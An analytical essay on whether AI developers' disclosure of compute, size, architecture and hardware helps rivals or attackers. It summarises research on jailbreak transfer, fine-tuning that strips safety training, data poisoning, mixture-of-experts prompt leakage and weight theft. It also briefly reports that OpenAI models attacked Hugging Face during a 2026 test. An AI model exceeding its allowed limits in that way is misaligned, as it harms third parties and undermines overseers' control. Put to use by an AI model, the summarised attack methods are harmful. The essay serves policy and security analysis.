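Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models were behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or six months if catching up requires the open model to score higher than the closed one. An earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025 put the average at three months.

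The true gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers focus more on the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. Still, companies with open models have stayed within months of the leaders even though the leaders publish almost no figures about compute or architecture.

This evidence can support either side. If a follower is only four to six months behind, publication can save it at most that long. But a small saving matters more when the gap is small. The one month that Cottier thinks EleutherAI saved was minor compared with the 23 months it took to copy GPT-3, but it would be a quarter of a four-month lead. A large laboratory would probably save less time than EleutherAI did, since it can run its own experiments faster.

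Followers also don't need to match the leader's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as much. Yet the two models' scores are close, at 148.2 and 150.0. Moonshot could benefit from several months of new methods and from the outputs of stronger models. Even with a precise compute figure for GPT-5, Moonshot would still have had to work out how to get a similar result with about a tenth of the compute.

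### Distillation and theft

Rivals can learn much more from a model's answers than from its parameter count. Through distillation, they can train their own models on those answers without knowing the original's size or how its developer built it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

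According to Anthropic, the companies wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers, and DeepSeek could use those grades in reinforcement learning. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A rival that can do this gets training data from the latest model almost immediately, even if the developer withholds details of its architecture.

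OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a letter to a US House committee. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs, Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports. OpenAI also said that Chinese companies had moved from copying chains of thought to combining synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning.

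The numbers in the complaints have grown since then. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between late April and early June 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Anthropic later put the number at more than 151 million between May and July, according to 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station's news site. OpenAI said in September that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked the main group of accounts to people at Moonshot.

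Most of this evidence comes from the companies making the accusations. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and that no independent investigator has published the account records or training data that would confirm the claims. Anthropic also uses the complaints to argue for chip export restrictions, which it has long supported.

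However, Chinese researchers have described the practice in their own publications. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

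Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still takes computing power. But it gives a rival training data and some of the benefit of the leader's methods, which a FLOP total does not. Developers can also limit distillation. IBTimes UK reports that, according to Anthropic's early evidence, new safeguards reduced the amount of data harvested by 90–99%. No developer has published a comparable estimate of what it gains by withholding its parameter counts.

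Stolen trade secrets can give a rival much more detail than these figures do. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages of confidential documents while secretly working with technology companies in China. The documents described the design of Google's TPU chips and GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer for training AI.

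Google publishes the type of chip it used for Gemini 2.5 and the number in each group. Ding took the engineering knowledge needed to build and run such systems. His case shows that AI companies have secrets worth stealing, but it is little evidence that a total compute figure is one of them. It does support keeping detailed designs secret, including some architectural ones.

### Knowing that an approach works

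A figure can still matter a great deal to a rival that has the money, chips and staff but does not know what to use them for. Cottier thinks that before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a similar model, but had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with scale. After OpenAI published its results, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. Cottier doesn't think the other material published about GPT-3 made much difference to them.

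GPT-3's parameter count was part of what rivals learned. The model was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2, and had a very similar design. If OpenAI had only shown that GPT-3 wrote well, rivals could not have been sure whether this was due to its size, its data or a new method. Cottier estimates that without the papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, anyone else would have taken about six months, with a range of 1 to 18, to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. For the strongest rivals, then, knowing that scale worked may have been much more useful than the detailed settings that helped EleutherAI.

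This is the best historical argument for keeping a simple figure secret. It is weaker for an ordinary new model today, because every leading developer already knows that larger training runs can produce better models. A rival can also see from a released model that its developer's approach worked. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that accelerated the development of GPT-3-like models, and a company that wants to sell its model can't avoid such publicity.

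The argument is stronger when a figure would contradict what rivals expect. If OpenAI had announced in August 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even without an exact number, a competitor planning a much larger pre-training run might have moved some of the money to post-training. A qualitative fact about architecture can have the same effect. News that OpenAI had used a looped transformer in GPT-6 Astra, for example, might persuade a competitor to put more researchers on that technique. In both cases, outsiders learned or inferred the basic fact without an official technical disclosure.

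Such information also loses value as rivals make their own discoveries. The lead on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A compute total published six months after release would often describe a model that others had already overtaken. A new design or a better way to divide compute could stay useful longer, because a rival can apply it to its next model.

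## Whether the figures help an attacker

Google says that publishing the figures could make its models easier to reverse-engineer and expose security vulnerabilities. Whether this is true depends on what an attacker wants to do. Some attackers misuse a model through its normal interface, for example by asking for help with fraud. Others try to make it misbehave, by getting around its safeguards or by planting instructions on a web page that someone else's AI agent will read. A spy might steal the weights, a saboteur might disrupt a site where a developer trains its models, and a hostile group might train a dangerous model of its own.

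| Attacker's goal | What training compute adds | What a parameter count adds | What a detailed architecture adds | What the hardware type adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through the normal interface | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Making the model misbehave | Nothing | A weak clue to which open-weight models resemble it | A better clue, and sometimes a weakness of that design | Almost nothing |
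| Stealing the weights | A hint of how valuable they are | The size of the files | How to run the model, though the files may reveal this | Which chips and software to search for flaws |
| Disrupting a training site | A rough idea of the site's size | Nothing | Nothing | How much power each chip uses |
| Training a dangerous model | The cost of the final run | A size to aim for | A design to copy | Which chips can do the job |

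Someone who misuses a model through its normal interface needs only an account and a request that the model will answer. For the other four goals, at least one of the figures would help somewhat, but the attacker usually has a better source for the same information or faces a much bigger obstacle.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security experts have long distrusted protection that depends on a secret design. Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military communication in the 19th century, argued that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should need to stay secret. A design is harder to protect because many people need to know it, and replacing it after a leak is slow and expensive.

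The opposite approach, security through obscurity, relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. Dark Reading's *Adversarial Transferability and the Death of Security-by-Obscurity in the Age of AI* warns that if a secret design is the only protection, nothing stops an attacker who learns it, whereas an attacker who learns the design of a good cipher still has to find the key.

Bommasani and colleagues, in their report for California's governor, think that experience in computer security "strongly suggests that 'security through obscurity' will not work for AI". They would let developers publish general information about a model's risks, especially risks already demonstrated in other models. For a specific vulnerability, they would first warn the companies that can fix it. This distinction gives no reason to withhold a parameter count, which doesn't describe a vulnerability, though a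 detailed description of a safety filter might reveal one.

A language model's weights are somewhat like a key, because nobody can run the model without them. OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture in 2020 but has kept the weights. An architecture is also hard to keep secret. The research organisation RAND (2024) notes in its report on protecting model weights that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise and that many employees need to know it. If a developer's security depended on hiding details such as the number of layers, it would be at risk as soon as an employee who knew them left for a competitor.

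But an owner can make a stolen key useless by replacing it, while a stolen copy of a model's weights keeps working whatever the developer does.

Kerckhoffs's principle also assumes that a designer can build a system that withstands attackers who know how it works. A good cipher does this by having too many possible keys for them to search. Nobody knows how to do the same for a language model, which responds to anyone, and there may always be some wording of a request that gets a harmful answer.

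*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument by comparing open language models with open-source software. Outsiders can find bugs in published code, and the fix is usually a few lines long. They can also find flaws in an open language model, but quick fixes are unreliable and sometimes only hide the flaw better, and retraining from scratch is expensive. If the model's weights are public, an attacker can also keep using the old version, perhaps against people who have never used the model.

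This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that openness makes AI safer as it can make software safer. It has little bearing on a FLOP total, which neither shows attackers a flaw nor helps outsiders find one to fix. A developer that withholds its weights can also replace a flawed model or add filters to it, whatever else it has published.

### Making a model misbehave

Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich reviewed research on how attacks improve as attackers learn more about a model. Attackers who can only send requests already succeed often. Access to the weights helps attackers most, because attacks that use the weights can outperform the best attacks that don't.

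Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to comply with harmful requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this to one of Meta's models with a single GPU and less than $200, as they report in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. A description of the architecture would not have been enough, because they had to change the weights.

Some attacks developed on open-weight models also work on closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to find text that got around their safeguards. The same text often worked on ChatGPT, although its developer had not published its size or architecture. It worked much less often on Anthropic's Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT was more vulnerable because one of their open models had been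 trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled it.

If attacks work better when the attacker's substitute model resembles the target, a developer that describes its architecture might help an attacker choose a better substitute. The best evidence for this comes from *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025), which reports tests of nine attacks on 181 models. In each attack, the attacker makes small changes to an input until the substitute gets it wrong, then tries that input on the target. Only some of the models had a defence against such attacks. Attackers did better when the substitute and the target either both had a defence or both lacked one, so a defender could benefit from hiding whether its model had one.

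This is an exception to the rule against obscurity, but the useful secret was whether the model had a defence, not its size or training compute. Attackers of a public chatbot can also easily test an input instead of guessing whether it will work.

Knowing about the training data can help an attacker in other ways. Models are often easier to manipulate in languages that make up a small share of their data, and an attacker with access to the data could see which languages these are. An attacker who wants to poison the data might also want to know how many tokens the developer uses. If harmful documents had to make up a fixed share of the data, the attacker could use the token count to calculate how many to plant.

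In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that roughly the same number of poisoned samples was enough for models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. If the result holds for leading models, which are much larger, knowing the token count would help an attacker poison them very little.

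Information about a model's safeguards is more dangerous than figures on its compute or architecture. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that access to the filters around a model makes attacks more successful, and that attackers who know how a developer filters its training data can get poisoned documents past the filter. Their term "pipeline" covers everything besides weights and data that explains how a developer built a model, which can include its settings and training hardware. But the attacks they cite under this heading exploit filters and other safeguards, and none exploits a parameter count or a type of chip.

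In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list the confidential information that a developer could share with outside safety testers and consider what would happen if it leaked. They think attackers could benefit from details such as filter thresholds, safety training data, and the ways testers had found around the safeguards. Their list contains no FLOP totals or parameter counts, perhaps partly because testers don't need them, so the omission is only weak evidence that these figures are harmless. They do mention that testers might work out a model's hidden width, but they describe this as a risk to intellectual property.

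### Weaknesses of mixture-of-experts models

Some attacks depend on the architecture. In a mixture of experts, a routing rule decides which experts process each token. Developers usually process several users' requests in one batch, and under some routing rules, tokens from different users compete for limited space at the same expert. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed in a small experiment that one user's request could then change the answer to another's. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could recover another user's text under certain conditions.

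These weaknesses don't exist in a model where every token passes through the same parameters. But to exploit them, an attacker would need to know much more than that the model is a mixture of experts. The attack on users' text worked only with a particular routing rule and tie-breaking method, and the attacker had to get requests into the victim's batch. The researchers demonstrated it on a two-layer model, far smaller than a commercial one. Google's disclosure that Gemini 2.5 is a mixture of experts reveals none of these details.

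A full description of the routing could help an attacker, but it could also help outside researchers warn the developer. The developer could avoid the problem by choosing a routing rule under which one user's tokens cannot affect another's. Kerckhoffs's advice works well here because this flaw has a technical cause that the developer can remove, unlike language models' general tendency to give harmful answers.

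### Stealing the weights

RAND chose to study the weights because they combine the results of a developer's spending on compute, data and research. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it without restrictions. RAND put the cost of running a model of GPT-4's generation at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Publishing the architecture would save someone who stole a model's weights some work. But RAND notes that the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and someone who can get into the systems that hold the weights may well find the software that runs them too.

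After interviewing 32 experts, RAND listed 38 methods that attackers might use to steal model weights. They include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, bribing employees, compromising suppliers and breaking into buildings. None of the 38 requires the attacker to know how many FLOPs the training took. The hardware type is more relevant, because an attacker could look for flaws in the chips or their software. But most developers use chips from Nvidia or Google, so an attacker who didn't know the type would have few possibilities to check.

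A model's parameter count indicates how large its weight files are. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each occupy one terabyte, which takes more than two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. RAND considers the large size of the weights an advantage for defenders because it makes copying easier to notice. A thief might want to know the size in advance to plan how to avoid detection, but an estimate within a factor of three would be good enough for most plans, and anyone who reached the files could see their exact size.

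Past leaks have depended on access to the model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta's Llama in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had given Llama's weights to approved researchers, and Mistral said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked its model. Meta had also published Llama's size and architecture, but the leaker already had the files and didn't need that information.

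Thieves may also want the design itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), counts new architectures and discoveries about scaling among the valuable methods that developers may need to protect. Such methods are harder to protect than weights. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. Publishing a new design of this kind would give spies what they might otherwise have to steal. This would mainly benefit organisations that can train large models, so the harm is mostly competitive.

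### Disrupting a training site

A saboteur needs to know where a site is, how it gets its power and cooling, and who can enter it. Training compute and architecture don't reveal any of this. The number of chips would give a rough idea of the site's size, which a saboteur could use to rule out smaller sites. Judging by OpenAI's total capacity, a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 110 megawatts.

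Satellite images already show large data centres, and figures published after a model's release describe a training run that has finished. The developer may also have spread the run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5. The name of the company that hosts the chips would be more useful to a saboteur than the figures, because it identifies whose buildings and employees to investigate.

### The cost of training a dangerous model

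Someone who wanted a powerful model without any safeguards could in principle train one. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, gives an idea of the cost. An H100 running at 35% utilisation performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the run would take:

4.6 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 370 million chip-hours

To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 170,000 chips. Renting them at $2 per hour would cost about $740 million. Buying them at an assumed $30,000 each would cost more than $5 billion, before paying for buildings and electricity. The same calculation for four earlier models shows how quickly the barrier has risen:

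| Model | Final training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Rent at $2 per chip-hour | Who could plausibly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 120 | $0.5 million | Many small companies and some criminal groups |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | $5 million | Well-funded start-ups and the richest criminal groups |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | 7,800 | $34 million | Large companies and most governments |
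| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 14,000 | $61 million | Large companies and most governments |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ (estimate) | 170,000 | $740 million | The largest companies and richer governments |

These costs cover only a final run that works the first time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, about 90 times the reported cost of DeepSeek-V3's final run. DeepSeek also had experienced engineers and had already built earlier models. A terrorist group could work out from Grok-3's exact FLOP total that it couldn't afford to train a copy.

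A group with $5 million could rent enough computing power for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, but it would have little reason to, because it can download DeepSeek-V3 for free and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Training from scratch makes sense only for someone who wants a more capable model than the best open-weight ones. That takes either an enormous budget or unusually good methods. Organisations with both are mostly large companies and governments, so disclosure to them again raises the question of whether the figures help a rival catch up.

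The barrier to reaching a given level of performance does fall over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute required halved about every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023. If this continued for three years, the compute needed to match Grok-3 would fall by a factor of about 23, and the cost of renting it would fall from $740 million to about $33 million, even if chips became no cheaper. Better methods drive this decline. Keeping important methods secret might slow it, but withholding the FLOP total for an existing model would have very little effect.

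For small groups, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques for improving a model after its main training run or for getting more out of it while it answers. These are often cheap and simple to apply, so a small team could use them to make a public model more dangerous without paying for a large training run. A developer worried about such groups therefore has more reason to be careful about disclosing its post-training methods than its parameter count.

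### Documented attacks in 2025 and 2026

The best-known cases of misuse did not depend on inside knowledge of a model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025* described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic said that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few. The group deceived Claude by pretending to do legitimate security testing. In both cases, the attackers used a product anyone could buy, from a company that publishes almost nothing about compute or architecture.

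None of the public accounts of the following thefts and intrusions mentions a published figure about a model's compute or size. The companies that Anthropic accused of distillation used fraudulent accounts, and Linwei Ding copied Google's documents while he worked there. OpenAI said in November 2025 that an intruder had taken information about some users of its developer service from Mixpanel, its analytics supplier. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so secrecy about their design could not have protected anyone.

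This evidence is weaker than it looks. Most leading developers withhold the figures, so attackers have had few to use. Reading a technical report also leaves no trace, so a company investigating an intrusion would rarely find out whether the intruder had used one to prepare. And many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

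A fair test of whether published figures help attackers would need many leading models with secret weights and published designs, and there are hardly any. GPT-3 was one, and its published figures led to no well-known attack, but few people had a strong reason to attack it in 2020. Open-weight models provide little evidence because their developers release the weights with the design, and the weights are far more useful to an attacker. Even if publishing an architecture doubled the rate of successful intrusions, nobody could detect it from so few cases.

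Zingg and colleagues call for research that measures how much each kind of openness adds to the risk. A developer could already do part of this research by asking two groups of security testers to attack the same closed model and telling only one group the model's training compute, size and architecture. The developer could then compare how many of each group's attacks succeed and how long they take.

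## What partial disclosure reveals and keeps back

A developer can publish only some facts about a model, give less precise figures, or publish them later. How much this reveals depends on what else is public. Both formulas for training compute multiply their terms, so an outsider who lacks one term can still estimate the total if that term varies little from run to run. Utilisation is usually between 20% and 40%, so guessing it causes a modest error. The number of chips could be a hundred or a hundred thousand, so an outsider who does not know it cannot estimate compute with the chip formula.

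| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can derive | What stays secret | Public use that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware type | Chip generation and supplier | Compute, energy, cost and model size | Studying export controls and dependence on suppliers |
| Type and number of chips | The cluster's peak speed | Total compute, unless the duration is also known | Comparing companies' resources |
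| GPU-hours and type | Compute to within about a factor of two, energy, rental cost | Number of chips, calendar time, model size | Tracking compute, cost and energy |
| Duration | Almost nothing without the number of chips | Compute, energy, cost and model size | Knowing how long a run lasts |
| Energy or emissions | Roughly the compute | Number of chips, calendar time, model size | Environmental accounting |
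| Provider | Whose data centres, and sometimes which chips | Every quantity | Studying dependence on cloud companies |
| A rounded figure or a range | The approximate scale | Small gains in efficiency | Long-run trends and legal thresholds |
| A statement that a threshold was crossed | A minimum for compute and cost | How far above the threshold the run went | Knowing which rules apply |
| Full figures after a delay | Everything, eventually | The newest model's details | Research on past progress |

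### Hardware type alone

If a developer says only that it trained its model on Nvidia H100s, outsiders learn the chips' supplier and generation. They can look up each chip's peak speed (989 trillion FLOP/s at the usual precision), memory (80 gigabytes) and maximum power (700 watts). They also know that the run can't have started before the H100 went on sale, and that the developer could have used 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the older A100 doesn't support.

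Readers who know only the hardware type cannot estimate the compute, energy or cost of training, because each depends on how many chips ran and for how long. Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick have almost the same total number of parameters (405 and 400 billion), and Meta trained both on H100s. Yet Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours, about 13 times as many as Maverick's 2.38 million. Readers also cannot infer a model's size from the hardware type, because developers split large models across many chips, so one chip's memory doesn't limit the size.

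A rival would learn almost nothing from knowing which chips a developer used, and an attacker little more, because the leading developers all buy from the same few suppliers or, like Google, make their own.

Naming the training chips without giving a number still has some public uses. Researchers who study export controls want to know which chips Chinese companies train on, so DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s helps them. Competition authorities may want to know how many developers depend on Nvidia. But the chip's name alone doesn't help anyone who wants to know a model's electricity use, its cost or the pace of progress.

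The 2025 transparency index gives no point to a company that names its chips without saying how many it used. It also gives no point to a company that names the chips it generally uses without saying which ones trained the model in question.

Google lost the point on Gemini 2.5 for this reason, although it disclosed slightly more than the chip type. It said it used "multiple" groups of 8,960 TPUv5p chips, or at least 17,920 chips. Each has a peak speed of about 459 trillion FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, two groups running for 60 days would perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten groups running for 120 days would perform 1.5 × 10²⁶. Google published nothing that rules out either case, or a larger one.

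Naming the hardware type matters more if the developer also publishes GPU-hours. The A100's peak speed is about a third of the H100's, so an outsider who knew the GPU-hours but not which of the two chips the developer used could misestimate training compute by a factor of about three.

### AI21 Labs: chips without a duration

AI21 Labs trained its Jamba models on about 1,500 processors, according to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*. Roughly 60% were Nvidia A100s and H100s, and roughly 40% were Google TPUv4s. The company earned the index's point for hardware, but it did not disclose the training duration, compute, tokens, energy use or cost.

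The processors' combined peak speed was between about 0.45 and 1.06 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, depending on how many of the 900 or so Nvidia chips were H100s. At 35% utilisation, they would have performed between 1.3 and 3.2 × 10²² FLOP per day. We can't calculate the total without knowing how long the run lasted. Ten days at the lower speed would total 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and 100 days at the higher speed would total 3.2 × 10²⁴, which is 24 times as much.

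AI21 Labs also disclosed that its larger model, Jamba 1.6 Large, has 94 billion active parameters. Dividing those two totals by six times the active parameter count gives 0.24 to 5.7 trillion training tokens, or about 3 to 60 per active parameter, so a rival couldn't tell whether the company had used more or less than the standard ratio of 20.

If AI21 Labs had also said that the run took 60 days, the estimate would narrow to between 0.8 and 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Duration alone is almost as uninformative as hardware type, since a 90-day run could use a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. But when a company has already published its chip count, duration is the last large unknown in the formula.

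Outsiders can sometimes get a rough upper limit on how long training lasted from dates that a company publishes for other reasons. AI21 Labs gave 5 March 2024 as the model's knowledge cutoff, after which it has no training data, and 22 August 2024 as the model's date. If training began after the cutoff, it lasted at most 170 days and used at most about 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These limits would be wrong if AI21 Labs started training earlier and added newer data along the way. Still, the estimate suggests that the run stayed below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the public might want to know.

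### Llama 4: from GPU-hours to compute

Meta disclosed no chip count and no duration for Llama 4, but it gave their product. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* lists 5.0 million GPU-hours for Llama 4 Scout and 2.38 million for Llama 4 Maverick, all on H100s with a maximum power of 700 watts. From these numbers an outsider can calculate the energy:

7.38 million hours × 700 watts ≈ 5.2 gigawatt-hours

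The index gave Meta no point for energy because Meta reported a figure in watts, which measure power rather than energy. Multiplying that figure by the number of chip-hours gives a rough estimate of the energy used, since chips don't always draw their maximum power and the rest of the server uses electricity too. At $2 per hour, renting the chips would have cost about $15 million.

The compute is nearly as easy to calculate. At a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 30–40% utilisation, 7.38 million GPU-hours come to between 0.8 and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also published what the other formula needs. Each model has 17 billion active parameters, and Meta pre-trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion:

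6 × 17 billion × 62 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The estimate from GPU-hours is 25–70% higher than the one from tokens. One commenter on Sevilla and colleagues' guide to such estimates guessed that they would be accurate within a factor of ten, and probably within a factor of two, and the Llama 4 figures fit that guess. An outsider who assumed that Meta had used 8-bit arithmetic would make a larger error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's 8-bit peak as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, and using 30–40% of that would give an estimate 2.5 to more than 3 times the one from tokens.

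The gap between the two estimates gives some indication of Meta's training efficiency. If the token formula is right, Meta achieved about 24% utilisation on Llama 4, compared with about 35% on Llama 3.1 405B. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently, which may explain some of the drop. The true figure for Llama 4 could be higher, because the formula leaves out some of the arithmetic in the attention mechanism and the GPU-hours may include work besides ordinary training. Although Meta didn't report utilisation for these models, a competitor could still compare the 24% estimate with its own utilisation to get an idea of how well Meta's training software works.

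This is a real example of the triangulation that worries Google. GPU-hours, tokens and active parameters each look harmless, but together they reveal Meta's GPU utilisation. The harm to Meta was probably small, because knowing that figure doesn't show a competitor how to improve its own, and anyone could already download the models.

Publishing both training compute and token count also lets readers estimate a model's parameter count, so a developer that wants to keep the model's size secret has to withhold at least one of them. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported using 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP to train Jurassic-2, and Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) lists 1.2 trillion training tokens for the model. Dividing the compute by six times the tokens gives about 83 billion parameters, assuming that every parameter was active.

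Meta's 7.38 million GPU-hours also leave out the largest part of the work, which was training the teacher model used for distillation. That model, Llama 4 Behemoth, has 288 billion active parameters. A participant in the online discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* estimated that training it took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight times as much as Scout and Maverick together. A rival that budgeted for a similar project from the published GPU-hours alone would set aside far too little. The public would also underestimate the cost, which is why Casper and colleagues want developers to count teacher models.

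### Energy, emissions and provider

An emissions figure can give away as much as GPU-hours do. Meta estimated that training the two Llama 4 models caused 1,999 tonnes of emissions. The index's instructions to companies include an example rate for American data centres of 0.375 tonnes per megawatt-hour. An outsider who had only the emissions figure and the chip type could work backwards:

1. 1,999 tonnes ÷ 0.375 tonnes per megawatt-hour ≈ 5,300 megawatt-hours, or 5.3 gigawatt-hours
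2. 5.3 gigawatt-hours ÷ 700 watts ≈ 7.6 million GPU-hours
3. 7.6 million GPU-hours at 30–40% utilisation ≈ 0.8–1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result is within 3% of the estimate from the published GPU-hours. Meta evidently calculated the emissions from the GPU-hours, so the match doesn't independently confirm the estimate. Dividing emissions by GPU-hours gives the same rate for both models, 0.27 kilograms per GPU-hour. But a developer that publishes emissions calculated this way can't keep its compute secret.

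Meta also reported a market-based emissions figure of zero, which it can claim because it buys enough renewable electricity to match its consumption. The 1,999 tonnes are location-based, so they reflect the local electricity grid. A developer that published only the market-based figure would not reveal its compute, but the public would also not learn how much electricity the run used.

A range can have a similar effect. AI21 Labs' 2024 estimate of 2 to 300 tonnes would be useless for working out compute, because the high end is 150 times the low end. But the company gave its energy use much more precisely, so anyone interested in its compute could have used that figure instead.

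Estimating compute from energy use requires a conversion rate, and a poor choice causes large errors. The index's example rate for A100s is 3.74 × 10²¹ FLOP per megawatt-hour, which seems to make no allowance for utilisation. Applied to Llama 4's energy use, it gives 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the figure calculated from tokens. The real rates were about 1.2 × 10²¹ for Llama 4 and 0.8–1.1 × 10²¹ for AI21 Labs in 2024. An outsider who used 10²¹ would have come close in both cases without knowing which chips the developer used, though newer chips do more computation per unit of energy.

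Google refused to give an energy figure for Gemini 2.5, telling the index team that precise, consistent measurement was "not technically feasible yet" and that no standard method existed. But Stanford CRFM accepts estimates to one significant figure, and an estimate can be as simple as Meta's. Google could have given the stronger reason it gave for withholding compute, which was that outsiders could use the number to work out others.

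Google published its total water use, about 24 billion litres in 2023. Company-wide totals like this reveal almost nothing about a single model. At the index's example rate of 1.8 million litres per 1,000 megawatt-hours, training both Llama 4 models would have taken about 9 million litres, equal to 0.04% of Google's total. OpenAI's published figures for its power capacity are also company-wide. That capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The figures are useful for planning electricity grids and seeing how fast the company is growing, but they don't show how OpenAI divides the capacity among its models.

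Naming the compute provider does not reveal how much compute a developer used, although it can indicate the type of hardware. AI21 Labs named Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. About 40% of its processors were TPUs, which Google makes and rents out, so Google must have hosted at least that share. The public can use this information to see how far smaller developers depend on cloud companies that sell competing models. The provider is usually obvious when a company trains in its own data centres.

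### Rounded figures and ranges

A developer that worries about precise inferences can publish a less precise number. How well this works for the ratio of training tokens to parameters, which a rival might use to learn how a developer divides its compute, depends on which number it blurs. The ratio is:

tokens per parameter ≈ compute ÷ (6 × active parameters²)

Because the parameter count is squared, a tenfold range in compute produces a tenfold range in the ratio, but a tenfold range in parameters produces a hundredfold range. The table uses the earlier example of a model with 200 billion active parameters and 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.

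| Compute, as published | Active parameters, as published | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | About 420 |
| One significant figure | One significant figure | 250 to 1,100 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | Exact | 125 to 1,250 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | One significant figure | 80 to 2,200 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ | 50 to 500 billion | 20 to 20,000 |

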